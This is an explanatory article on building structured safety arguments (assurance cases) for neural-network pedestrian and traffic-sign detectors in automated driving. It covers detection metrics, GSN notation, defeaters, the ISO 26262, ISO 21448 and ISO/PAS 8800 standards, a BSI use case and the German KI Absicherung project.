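# Structured assurance cases for machine-learning perception in automated driving

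## What a safety argument for a learned detector has to show

An assurance case, also called a safety case, is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Engineers in many industries write one before a system goes into service, and the automotive safety standards also call for one. In automated driving, the case has to cover perception, the function that turns sensor data into outputs such as "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead". *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (Krook, Selvaraj and colleagues, 2022) divides a driving system into components that sense, plan and act. If the sensing component misses a pedestrian, the planning component lacks the information it needs to brake for them, even if it is well programmed.

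### How a network finds a pedestrian

The detector is a neural network that takes a camera image as a grid of numbers and passes it through many layers of arithmetic. The coefficients in those layers, called weights, determine the output. A training procedure sets the weights, rather than a programmer. The developer supplies images in which people have drawn a box around each pedestrian, and the procedure gradually adjusts the weights so that the network's boxes move closer to the drawn ones.

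Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025) built a typical learned detector in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*. Its first part, the backbone, is a network already trained to classify ordinary photographs. With some added layers, it turns a street image into a map of visual features. Three small output stages, called heads, then use this map to predict a pedestrian's centre, height and a fine correction to the position. Each resulting box has a confidence score between 0 and 1. Because the network tends to produce several boxes for one person, a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the highest-scoring box and drops those that overlap it heavily.

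LiDAR sensors time the return of laser pulses to produce a cloud of points. A network trained on these clouds outputs three-dimensional boxes, each with a heading. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) describes pedestrian detection from single camera or LiDAR frames as the use case of KI Absicherung, a German project on safety arguments for such networks.

### How engineers score a detection

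Engineers assume the drawn boxes are correct and use them as ground truth. A detector's box almost never matches the drawn one to the pixel, so they measure the agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together.

Suppose the drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size, 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. This counts as a hit under the customary threshold of 0.5. With a shift of 20 pixels, the IoU drops to 2,000/6,000, or 0.33, and the evaluation records two errors, a missed detection (false negative) and a false detection (false positive), even though the detector plainly reacted to someone.

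*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) describes the usual way to count a pedestrian detector's errors. The evaluation discards every detected box whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. It then takes the remaining boxes in order of decreasing confidence and pairs each with the annotated box it overlaps most. Extra detections of the same pedestrian count as false, and annotated boxes left unpaired count as missed. The miss rate is the number of missed pedestrians divided by the number of all annotated pedestrians. A higher threshold removes false detections but also turns some hits into misses, so a miss rate means very little without its threshold.

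The choice of pedestrians matters at least as much. Researchers commonly compare detectors on the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a dataset of street images. This subset contains pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. The published detectors that Feifel and colleagues list have miss rates of 8.7% to 11.0% on this subset and 32.6% to 53.3% on heavily hidden pedestrians, averaged over nine threshold settings. Feifel and colleagues also show an image in which the subset leaves out a person standing directly in front of the car. To address this, they separately score clearly visible pedestrians within roughly 22 metres, the distance they calculate an emergency braking system needs at 30 km/h.

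The rule for matching detections to real objects is also a convention. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) uses an IoU threshold of 0.5 for cars in LiDAR data, while the KITTI benchmark requires 0.7 and the nuScenes benchmark uses the distance between box centres instead of overlap. A safety argument that cites a miss rate therefore has to specify the objects, threshold and matching rule used to calculate it.

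### Writing the argument down

Many assurance cases use Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York began developing in the early 1990s. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association, maintains the definition. In its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), a goal is a rectangle containing one claim. A strategy, drawn as a parallelogram, explains how the goals beneath it support the goal above. A solution, drawn as a circle, points to an item of evidence. Contexts set the scope of a claim. Assumptions are ovals marked A, each containing an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". Justifications are ovals marked J and give the reason for a choice. A hollow diamond under a goal means that the author has not yet argued for it. Arrows with solid heads run from a claim to its support, and arrows with hollow heads run from a claim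 to its context.

A small argument for a pedestrian detector in an emergency braking system could have eight nodes (the limit of one in a thousand is invented for the illustration):

- G1, the top goal: "The detector reports pedestrians in the braking zone well enough for emergency braking to be acceptably safe."
- C1, a context attached to G1: dry streets in daylight, speeds up to 30 km/h, a braking zone of 22 metres.
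- S1, the strategy under G1: argument over accuracy, speed and the validity of the test.
- G2, a goal under S1: "On the test images, the detector misses at most one in a thousand pedestrians in the braking zone."
- A1, an assumption attached to G2: "The annotations of the test images are correct."
- G3, a goal under S1: "The detector delivers its boxes within 0.4 seconds."
- G4, a goal under S1 with a hollow diamond: "The test images represent the streets described in C1."
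- Sn1, a solution under both G2 and G3: the test report, with counts of misses and measured running times.

G1 depends on three sub-claims, G2, G3 and G4. The drawing represents the claim that G1 holds if all three do, but does not prove it. SCSC warns that using GSN does not establish the truth of an argument. None of the example's eight nodes records who decided that one miss in a thousand is safe enough.

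### Defeaters, and when a claim counts as settled

A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim, its evidence or the step between them. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a small drone whose developers claim that it can fly safely in current wind conditions. The defeater begins with "unless" and names unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by their target. A rebutting defeater gives a reason why the claim may be false, such as a second test run in which the detector missed ten pedestrians in a thousand. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example by showing that the annotators overlooked people in the shade, so the report could not count them as missed. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference from the evidence to the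 claim, as the question about one miss in a thousand does. In GSN, a reviewer draws a defeater as a dashed arrow to its target and puts a cross over the target if the challenge succeeds. SCSC cautions against challenging valid evidence when the fault lies in how the author uses it. That mistake is easy to make with test reports on neural networks, because the counts are usually right and the errors are in the conclusions people draw from them.

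People who write an assurance case want their system to pass, so *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for stricter assurance cases, calls for a systematic and documented search for defeaters, on a par with the hazard log that safety engineers keep. One technique is the countercase, an assurance case for the negation of the top claim. The search also needs a stopping rule. According to *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. Accepting a doubt does not remove it, so Gohar and colleagues want the record of every defeater to state the risk that remains after mitigation.

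A sub-claim can have one of three statuses. It is discharged if a competent reviewer could accept its evidence for the stated operating conditions. It is discharged under assumptions if the evidence would be sufficient only given a named assumption that nobody has shown to hold. Otherwise it is open. In the example, timing the detector on the vehicle's own computer could discharge G3. G2 is at best discharged under assumptions, because it rests on A1. G4 is open, so G1 is too, whatever the test report contains. Published arguments also have such gaps. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) develops the reliability branch of its argument but marks the goal for other properties, including robustness, as undeveloped.

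### Why the usual software argument fails

The safety argument for ordinary software follows the steps engineers take to build the software. They write down what the component must do, refine this into a design and then into code, and check each stage against the one before. Reviewers can then trace a line of code back to the hazard it helps prevent.

A safety argument for a trained detector has no complete specification to start from. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) illustrates this with pedestrian recognition. A developer can require a component to "identify pedestrians" and can write partial rules, such as the paper's suggestion that a pedestrian must be less than 9 feet tall, which would filter out some false detections. But people recognise pedestrians partly from examples, and no list of necessary and sufficient conditions captures the category. The training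 images stand in for the missing specification, and they are inherently incomplete. Dangerous situations, for example, may hardly appear in them because they are rare. Successful training shows only that the network fits the examples, within the limits of the model and the learning algorithm, so it does not count as verification.

The weights are also hard to inspect. A reviewer can ask what a line of code is for, but cannot usefully ask the same of one weight among several million. Retraining on the same images can produce quite different weights, which makes it hard to reuse an earlier safety assessment. Salay and colleagues found that about 40% of the 34 techniques ISO 26262 listed for individual software units did not apply to a learned component at all. The rule against using one variable name for several purposes, for instance, has no counterpart in a network.

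The remaining source of evidence is testing, but test results are hard to extrapolate to operation. Zhao and colleagues define a network's failure probability as the total probability of meeting, in operation, an input on which the network errs. This probability depends on the road as much as on the network. For example, suppose a detector misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 20% at dusk. If 5% of the pedestrians in the test set appear at dusk, the measured miss rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.95%. On a route where 30% of pedestrians appear at dusk, the same detector misses 6.7%. Other conditions that affect the miss rate may not be labelled in the test set at all. Small changes in an image can also alter the output abruptly, so a correct detection in one frame does not guarantee one in a similar frame.

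Salay and colleagues still did not rule out learned components. Where a task cannot be completely specified, they recommended relaxing the demand for a complete specification and asking instead for specified training data, measures of coverage, and safeguards such as a second, differently trained recogniser. That seems the right trade-off, though it replaces a claim of correctness with a claim about how often the detector fails and what happens when it does.

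### What the two main standards cover

The ISO 26262 series, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers functional safety, meaning hazards that arise when electrical or electronic systems malfunction. The developer identifies hazardous events and rates each by the severity of the harm, the exposure to the situation and people's ability to control it. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A for the lowest risk to D for the highest; below A, ordinary quality management suffices. The software requirements inherit the level from the safety goal, and the level determines how rigorous the methods must be. The edition that Salay and colleagues examined makes no recommendation about independent parallel redundancy at levels A and B, recommends it at C and strongly recommends it at D. All this applies to the computer and the code that run a detector.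 But ISO (2018) states that the standard "does not address the nominal performance of E/E systems", meaning how well they work when nothing is broken. A network that executes exactly as programmed but overlooks a pedestrian in a dark coat may contain no fault in the standard's sense.

ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It addresses functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in the specification or limits of performance that can lead to harm without any fault. It includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats and the faults that ISO 26262 covers. The developer has to make known unsafe scenarios safe by changing the system or restricting its use, and search for unknown ones until few enough remain. For each hazard, the standard requires a quantitative acceptance criterion, a level of risk that the developer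 must show the system meets before release, but it leaves the choice of number to the developer. It offers little guidance specific to machine learning. ISO has listed it for revision since October 2025.

Krook and colleagues, for example, allow one collision with a pedestrian at 20 to 30 km/h per 10 million hours of driving. They assume one incident with a pedestrian per 100 hours on urban roads with a speed of 30 km/h, so at most one incident in 100,000 may end in such a collision. This limit applies to the whole vehicle and does not give the detector's permitted miss rate, since a pedestrian missed in one frame may be detected in the next. Neither ISO 26262 nor ISO 21448 specifies how to derive a miss rate from this limit or what evidence would support that rate for a trained network. ISO has since addressed AI components directly in ISO/PAS 8800.

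## What ISO/PAS 8800 expects the argument to contain

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a publicly available specification, a type of document that ISO issues faster than full International Standards and with a narrower consensus. ISO charges 227 Swiss francs for the 172-page document, despite the term "publicly available".

### Scope, and the border with the other standards

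The specification applies to safety-related electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. It also covers uses of AI outside perception. ISO gives the example of an engine control unit that uses AI to optimise its performance, which falls under ISO/PAS 8800 but not ISO 21448. The specification concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

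ISO/PAS 8800 tailors ISO 26262 to address malfunctions in AI systems and extends ISO 21448 with a model of what causes their functional insufficiencies. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that the trained model and the AI system around it come under ISO/PAS 8800, while conventional components stay under ISO 26262 even if they sit inside the AI system. In a pedestrian detector, the network would therefore come under ISO/PAS 8800, while the code that resizes the camera image and the non-maximum suppression that drops duplicate boxes would stay under ISO 26262. A function with cameras or LiDAR also needs ISO 21448.

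Hazard analysis is outside the scope of ISO/PAS 8800. ISO leaves it to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle, who work under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or ISO/TS 5083. ISO/TS 5083 is a technical specification for the design, verification and validation of safe automated driving systems, and one of its annexes applies ISO/PAS 8800 to these systems. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) lists the specification as a 2025 publication.

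In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) argue that ISO/PAS 8800 can apply to a component even if it has no integrity level under ISO 26262. Their example is a hands-off driving function for motorways. Its perception module wrongly places the car on the motorway when it is on a similar road alongside, and the function offers to take over the steering. Their ISO 26262 analysis assigns no integrity level because the driver remains responsible. Their ISO 21448 analysis still finds a hazard that could cause severe injuries, so they conclude that ISO/PAS 8800 applies.

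### The lifecycle and the evidence it yields

The lifecycle begins with the assurance argument because ISO considers it "not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk when applications vary so widely and the technology changes so quickly, so each project has to argue its own case. The clause on assurance arguments covers their context, the categories of evidence, the roles of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, and the evaluation of the result. An annex contains an example structure. In the August 2024 draft, the annex includes "assurance claim points", where the author argues separately for confidence in one element of the case. The draft gives an example each for an assumption, an inference and an item of evidence. Writing the argument forces the author to decide early what evidence the claims will need, though it produces no evidence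 about the detector.

**Safety requirements for the AI system.** *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British Standards Institution (BSI), sets out the requirements for this step and several later ones. The developer defines the input space, which is the conditions and data formats the system will encounter. Every refined requirement must trace back to a request, assumption or critical scenario from the vehicle engineers, or to a possible cause of a functional insufficiency. The developer must also tell the vehicle engineers where the AI system fails its requirements or meets them in only part of the input space. The resulting list of known insufficiencies is unusually useful to a reviewer because most other documents in an assurance case exist to support the claim.

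**Data.** The developer defines a lifecycle for the datasets, from collection to maintenance, analyses each dataset for gaps that could lead to a violation of a safety requirement, and provides a countermeasure for each gap. The dataset requirements must trace to the safety requirements. The evidence consists of the dataset specification, the safety analyses and the records of each phase. These records would support a sub-claim that the test images represent the streets where the system is intended to operate.

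**Design.** The developer justifies the choice of AI technology, allocates requirements to components and argues that the design measures work. The developer must also assess differences between the computer used for development and the one in the car. Skoglund and colleagues illustrate one design measure with a network that estimates the charge of an electric car's battery. A simple conventional monitor reads voltage and temperature, and can block the network's output before the battery overheats. They caution that the monitor must be able to intervene in every failure mode, or some of the safety requirements still apply to the network. A pedestrian detector has no equally simple physical quantity to check its output against. The evidence from this step is the architecture, the documented development process and the implemented component.

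Verification tests the AI system against its requirements and must also give confidence that the system does nothing unintended. Validation checks that the requirements from the vehicle level are met once the AI system is integrated into the larger system. Every component test needs a pass/fail criterion. These steps produce a verification report, an integrated system and a validation report.

ISO/PAS 8800 refers to ISO 26262 for methods of deriving test cases, such as equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs on which the software should behave alike. This approach is weak for images, because a network that detects one pedestrian at dusk in light rain may miss another in the same conditions. Skoglund and colleagues would add methods designed for AI, such as statistical tests with a confidence interval and searches that use the network's gradients to find inputs on which it fails.

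In the safety analysis, the developer estimates the risk of an error found in testing, looks for its cause in the requirements, the data or the model, and chooses a countermeasure. Abbaspour and colleagues list established techniques for this, including fault trees, which work backwards from an unwanted event to combinations of causes. The resulting record, which traces an observed error to its remedy, can support the claim that the developer dealt with the known weaknesses, but it cannot show that no others exist.

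After release, the developer monitors the system, collects field data and periodically re-evaluates the argument. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, any modified AI system needs a new approval before it returns to service. Field data can confirm an assumption made before release or reopen a sub-claim previously considered settled.

### The BSI use case

Hawkins works through one pass of this lifecycle for a traffic-sign detector on an automated vehicle in the UK. Each camera image is pre-processed, then a network draws boxes around the signs and classifies them. The results go into a database of surrounding objects, which the vehicle uses to make decisions.

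The example starts at vehicle level, with a permissible number of missed stop signs per 1,000 miles. Hawkins does not give the number. Dividing it by the stop signs the vehicle expects to meet over that distance would give the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. The system architect then considers the frame rate, the number of frames needed for a decision, the top speed and the braking distance. Three safety requirements (SR) for the network follow:

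- SR1: correct detection of stop signs on the planned path in 95% of the frames in which one stands within 80 metres.
- SR2: where there is no stop sign, no detection of one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- SR3: a position within 1.2 metres of the true one.

These requirements are less precise than they look, and a tester would have to interpret them. If a tester pools the frames from all signs, a detector could satisfy SR1 while missing one sign in twenty in all of its frames, provided it found the others in every frame. SR2 most likely means that at least 99% of frames without a sign must be free of false detections. At an assumed ten frames per second, that would still permit a false stop sign every ten seconds on average, which later stages would have to filter out.

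Hawkins next turns the three requirements into one that developers can use in training. MLR1 (machine learning requirement 1) requires a mean average precision of at least 0.90 for stop signs. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real signs that the detector finds. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the confidence threshold changes, and the mean is normally taken over object classes.

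A detector can pass MLR1 and still fail SR1, the requirement from which MLR1 is derived. For example, a detector might find 90% of stop signs with no false detections and miss the other 10% at every threshold. Its average precision is 0.90 × 1.00 = 0.90, so it passes MLR1. With one sign per frame, it detects the sign in only 90% of frames and fails SR1.

Position has a similar problem, because average precision measures it by intersection over union rather than in metres. Hawkins asks for a calculation showing that boxes with too little overlap also violate the 1.2-metre limit. The safety argument needs the converse, that every sign placed more than 1.2 metres out also fails the overlap test. Otherwise a badly placed sign could count as correct. Hawkins states that the choice of 0.90 needs a justification against all three safety requirements, but the use case does not give one, so the sub-claim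 that MLR1 satisfies them remains open.

MLR2 extends the same threshold to variations in rain, fog, glare and ambient light, and to obscured or damaged signs. Hawkins derives five data requirements (DR) from these two requirements and reports how a set of about 52,000 images from German roads, with 43 classes of sign, meets them. The statuses in the table are an assessment of that evidence.

| Data requirement | Evidence in the use case | Status |
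|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the vehicle's camera | A different camera with comparable performance and the same resolution | Open: no evidence on the camera's mounting or on driving on the left |
| DR2: only signs found on UK roads | A check for irrelevant German signs, followed by their removal | Discharged under the assumption that the check found them all |
| DR3: each box encloses the entire sign, even if something hides part of it | Training for the annotators and random checks of their boxes | Open: no error rate from the checks |
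| DR4: equal numbers of samples for every sign in the UK regulations of 2016 | Rare wildlife warnings merged into one class, surplus speed-limit signs left out | Open: no evidence that 43 German classes cover the UK signs |
| DR5: samples for each viable combination of conditions | Additional synthetic images with fog, glare and rain | Open: no counts for the combinations |

DR5 is much more demanding than it looks, because the listed conditions have four levels each for rain, fog and glare, and three each for light, obscured signs and damage, which makes 1,728 combinations. Some will not be viable, but if all were, 52,000 images spread evenly across them and 43 classes would average 0.7 images for each pairing of combination and class. Hawkins reports a shortage only for heavy rain, but most combinations would probably have few real images or none.

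In the example, the developers build the network by adapting a model from an autonomous truck. They train many candidates, select one by its trade-off between missed and false detections, and log their choices. People who took no part in development assemble a separate verification set, with extra images at the extremes and difficult combinations such as fog, poor light and a partly hidden sign. Their independence makes the set less likely to repeat the developers' blind spots.

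The use case simulates fog by adding haze to images. In the main verification result, the selected model keeps its mean average precision at 0.90 or above up to a haze level of 0.5. This could be enough to support a narrow claim about the simulated haze, but not MLR2, whose range includes high fog, unless someone shows what a haze level of 0.5 corresponds to on a road. Hawkins also sets the goal that the detector should spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but the use case contains no measurement of human drivers. Hawkins recognises that developers may need to renegotiate the requirements after verification, for instance by limiting operation to a certain level of fog.

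The example ends at the verification of the component. It assumes that other work covers hardware faults and conventional software faults, and it does not cover validation in the vehicle or monitoring after release. Hawkins calls the resulting argument "compelling". The example is useful for showing how the documents fit together, but its evidence is not enough for a reviewer to accept the top claim.

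### Who supplies the numbers

In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety work behind BMW's first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h and lets the driver look away from the road. They object that ISO/PAS 8800 expects the vehicle-level acceptance criterion to be already broken down into error rates for the AI component, in accordance with ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, which nobody has done. The missing figure for stop signs per 1,000 miles is an example of this gap. They write that those standards do not provide the breakdown for Level 3 systems, so BMW and its partners developed their own statistical framework.

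ISO argues in its defence that a framework has to leave the numbers to the application, which is persuasive for thresholds. In the BSI example, the system must detect a stop sign at 80 metres, whereas emergency braking at 30 km/h requires a pedestrian to be detected within about 22 metres. A common miss rate for both would be arbitrary, and a figure fixed in 2024 would soon be out of date. But this defence does not address Werling and colleagues' complaint that a method for deriving a component's error rate from a tolerable accident rate is missing. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves that task to higher-level standards, which BMW's engineers found insufficient for it.

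Without such a method, a developer can follow the prescribed steps and still arrive at unsupported figures. Abbaspour and colleagues show how easily this happens in an example they describe as a proof of concept. Their module for recognising permitted roads must classify at least 99% of cases correctly, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and compute a confidence score at least five times a second. If each score counts as a classification, ten hours contain 180,000 of them, and 99% accuracy would allow 1,800 errors rather than one. As a remedy, they propose estimating the resulting risk in tests, comparing it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tightening the requirements until the system meets it.

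The choice of approach also limits what a certificate of conformity could mean. A certifier could attest that the developer had produced the required documents and justified each step. The developer's own acceptance criterion would determine whether a detector misses few enough pedestrians, and the certifier would have to examine that criterion separately.

*I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) raises a different objection, about coverage. It builds a GSN argument for a vehicle that contains a large language model and finds that the solutions in ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 21448 do not fully address the problems such models bring, including slow responses. This gap matters little for a conventional pedestrian detector, but it shows the drawback of a document that covers AI in general and few methods in detail.

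### The revision and the new UN rules

ISO lists the 2024 specification as due for revision and plans to replace it with a series of full standards. It registered two projects on 7 October 2026. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (2026) will contain definitions and concepts. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026) will set general requirements and the lifecycle for any AI technology, and later parts will refine them for particular methods such as machine learning. Registration comes at the start of the process, so developers will work with the 2024 text for some time.

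In June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) approved what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving. The regulations make a safety case part of the approval process. Under the proposal for one of the two texts, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer must document a comprehensive safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task. The manufacturer must also run a safety management system, validate the vehicle in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, and monitor it after release. According to a March 2026 session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, Japan's co-chair of the drafting group said that the drafts rely more on these elements than on strict test methods and pass/fail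 criteria.

ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) lists the EU, Canada, China, Japan, the UK and the US among the framework's supporters and gives late July 2026 as the expected date of entry into force. The required safety case covers the whole automated driving system, so an argument for its pedestrian detector would form one branch. The requirement does not apply to a pedestrian detector that only triggers emergency braking in a car with a human driver, because that detector is part of a system that does not perform the entire driving task.

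## How the KI Absicherung project built its argument

When the German project KI Absicherung ("AI assurance") started, carmakers had no automotive standard written for trained networks. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 five years later. The project ran from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2022. Volkswagen led the consortium, with the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS as deputy and scientific coordinator. According to Fraunhofer IAIS's *Safe AI for autonomous driving*, the budget was 41 million euros, of which the German economics ministry paid 19.2 million. The project's detectors worked on single frames, so other components had to track people from one frame to the next.

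Sources differ on the number of partners. Fraunhofer IAIS lists four carmakers, five suppliers, seven technology companies and eight research institutions, 24 in total. *AI assurance*, from consortium member Fraunhofer IKS, gives 28 without listing them. Fraunhofer IAIS separately names three external technology partners and a project-management company. Adding these four gives 28, which probably explains the difference.

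### From the street to a requirement

*An Integrated Approach to a Safety Argumentation for AI-Based Perception Functions* (Mock, Scholz et al., 2021) calls the project's approach risk-based. The engineers start from the harm the vehicle could cause and collect evidence that the risk is low enough. *Towards Safe AI for Automated Driving*, a 2021 talk by Volkswagen engineer Hüger, sets out the steps.

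The specification comes first and covers the ODD (operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work), the perception function and the system around it. In the project's architecture, the camera image goes through pre-processing, the network, post-processing and a plausibility check. The architecture also includes a separate monitor. To describe the ODD, the partners built an ontology, a structured vocabulary for everything that can vary in a street scene. According to *Schlussbericht KI-Absicherung* (Nagel, 2022), the final report of the supplier Valeo, the partners compared 19 street layouts in early 2020 and picked two for the next batch of synthetic images. One worked example in the ontology traced the physical effects of a pedestrian's sunglasses.

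The hazard analysis comes next. Safety engineers state a safety goal for each hazard and derive requirements for the network from these goals. The result is a safety contract, which states what the network guarantees and under which assumptions.

The 36-month schedule forced the partners to do nearly all the work in parallel. Under the plan, the first safety measures were due by month 18, but the partners had until month 24 to first derive requirements from the safety goals. Nagel reports that in mid-2020 Valeo's engineers wanted to assign metrics to the requirements but had only provisional requirements, so they started with a set from a paper by Lydia Gauerhof of Bosch. Developers were therefore building measures before they had final requirements. Such a measure may well reduce errors, but it supports the safety argument only if someone later checks it against the requirement the vehicle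 needs.

### The catalogue of safety concerns

KI Absicherung used the term "safety concern" for an underlying weakness of network-based perception that may make the system unsafe. Hüger traces the catalogue of concerns to papers by Willers and colleagues, Sämann and colleagues, and Schwalbe and colleagues.

Schwalbe places the concerns in a chain of events that ends in a hazard. Snow, for example, can trigger an error in a network that generalises poorly, meaning that it copes badly with images unlike those in its training set. The network overlooks a pedestrian, the vehicle fails to brake, and someone is in danger. The concerns are the weaknesses that let the snow have this effect. Schwalbe lists twelve:

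- **Data:** wrong or missing labels, poor separation of training and test data, unrepresentative data, an inadequate description of the ODD, changes in the world over time, and unknown behaviour in rare critical situations.
- **Network characteristics:** unreliable confidence scores, brittleness, behaviour that people cannot understand, and implausible outputs.
- **Metrics:** measures of performance that do not reflect safety.
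- **Other:** inefficient algorithms, which may need too much memory or process too few frames per second.

Someone writing an assurance case can use each concern directly as a defeater. Suppose a test report gives a miss rate of 1%. If neighbouring frames from the same drive went into both the training set and the test set, the detector was tested partly on scenes almost identical to those it was trained on, and the report is much weaker evidence. If the miss rate gives a distant person on the pavement the same weight as someone in front of the car, the figure may be correct and still not support the safety claim. With a catalogue, each team no longer has to think of these doubts for itself, but an argument that answers all twelve still assumes that the catalogue omits nothing important.

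### Mechanisms and evidence workstreams

According to Hüger, the project developed and evaluated about 80 mechanisms, which are techniques for measuring or reducing a concern. Nagel sorts them by analogy with medicine, where some examinations only observe the patient and others intervene in the body. External techniques work from outside the network, for instance by altering its input images and observing the output. Introspective techniques examine the network's internal activity, a third class changes the network itself, and a fourth combines these approaches. The engineering company umlaut, for example, worked on heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the output. It wanted to use them to verify a network beforehand and to spot anomalies while the vehicle is driving.

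The project brought machine-learning and safety specialists together in "evidence workstreams", with four roles, to turn such techniques into evidence. The method developer implements a measure against a particular weakness and proposes metrics for its effect. The data engineer manages the dataset and checks whether it allows a statistically meaningful test. The test engineer specifies the test, and the safety engineer judges whether the result is valid evidence.

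The group ranks the available measures for a weakness and designs the test before it implements the ones it chooses. If a measure proves effective, the safety engineer can use the result in the assurance case. Otherwise the group combines it with other measures, tries a different one or recommends changes to the requirements or the architecture. In Hüger's outline, each mechanism gets a metric, a test strategy and a "mini-GSN" (a small argument in Goal Structuring Notation that links the mechanism to a claim).

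Schwalbe's criteria for valid evidence suit the safety engineer's job well. The method used to produce the evidence must measure what the claim is about and have a track record of working, and the team must have applied it correctly. A claim about performance also needs representative test data and a statistically significant result.

Designing the test in advance makes it harder to choose one later that favors the method. The method developer runs the test, though, which is the weak point. In Hawkins's traffic-sign example, people who took no part in development assemble the verification data. A reviewer of a mini-GSN could reasonably ask for similar independence, or at least for someone else to repeat the test.

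### Four categories of evidence

Project members sorted the evidence according to how failures arise. For example, gaps in the training data cause a weakness in the network, which causes a failure such as a missed pedestrian. Engineers can measure the failures or the weakness, show that they reduced the weakness during development, or show that the vehicle can cope with it on the road. The sub-claims and assumptions in the table apply this scheme to a pedestrian detector.

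| Category | Example | Sub-claim it could support | What else must hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual failure rates | Miss rate on a test set | The detector misses few enough relevant pedestrians | The test set represents the ODD, and the result carries over to untested images |
| Evaluation of insufficiencies | Loss of performance in rain or blur | A known weakness stays within a limit | The metric captures the weakness, and the limit has a justification |
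| Design-time controls | Coverage of the training data | The developers reduced a weakness | The measure actually affects performance on the road |
| Operation-time controls | Detection of out-of-distribution inputs | The vehicle notices when it cannot rely on the detector | The monitor recognises unfamiliar inputs, and the vehicle has a safe response |

Miss rates are the most direct evidence, but project members did not expect them to be enough. They wanted evidence from the other categories to justify extrapolating from the test set to the road. This is sensible, but the scheme has no rule for how much that evidence should count. For example, reviewers have to judge for themselves how much a good result on brittleness increases confidence in a miss rate of 1%.

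One analysis shows how evidence from different categories can be combined. Project members plotted each pedestrian's size in the image against how well the network had detected that person. Larger figures generally scored better, but some scored badly, and when the analysts looked at those images, they found that some showed people on bicycles. An average over all pedestrians would have hidden this. The analysts hypothesized that the network handles cyclists poorly, which they could test as an insufficiency and address with more training images. The plot helped them find a possible weakness, but it gives little information about groups of people that nobody thought to check.

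### Brittleness, from concern to GSN node

A brittle network is one whose output changes sharply when something small disturbs the image, such as sensor noise or light rain. Hüger uses this concern to illustrate the full route to evidence:

1. The requirement is that the detector keeps its performance under reasonable perturbations. Engineers derive these from the ODD, the data and the sensor specifications.
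2. The metric is performance under corruption, for instance the miss rate on images with added rain, noise or blur. Project members also wanted tests on recordings of real disturbances.
3. One measure is AugMix, which trains the network on mixtures of altered images. Another is a Wiener filter against adversarial attacks, which are deliberate and barely visible changes to an image. The filter converts the image into its frequencies, where the attacks leave clear traces, suppresses the traces and converts the image back before the network receives it.
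4. The evidence is the effectiveness of the measure according to the metric.

Nagel includes GSN graphs both for robustness in general and for the brittleness workstream. A much smaller version could have the following nodes, in which the wording and all numbers are invented:

- G1, the top goal: "The detector misses at most 5% of relevant pedestrians under each perturbation in C1."
- C1, a context attached to G1: a list of perturbations and their maximum strengths, including moderate rain.
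- S1, the strategy under G1: argument over each perturbation in the list.
- G2, a goal under S1: "In moderate rain, the detector misses at most 5% of relevant pedestrians."
- A1, an assumption attached to G2: "Simulated rain affects the detector as real rain does."
- Sn1, a solution under G2: a test report with a miss rate in simulated rain of 20% before AugMix and 12% after it.

Sn1 is good evidence that AugMix works, but it is also evidence that G2 is false. The safety argument depends on the remaining miss rate, however large the improvement. Project members called for justified limits on such metrics, but the justification has to come from the risk at vehicle level. Even if AugMix had reduced the miss rate to 4%, the argument would establish G2 only under assumption A1.

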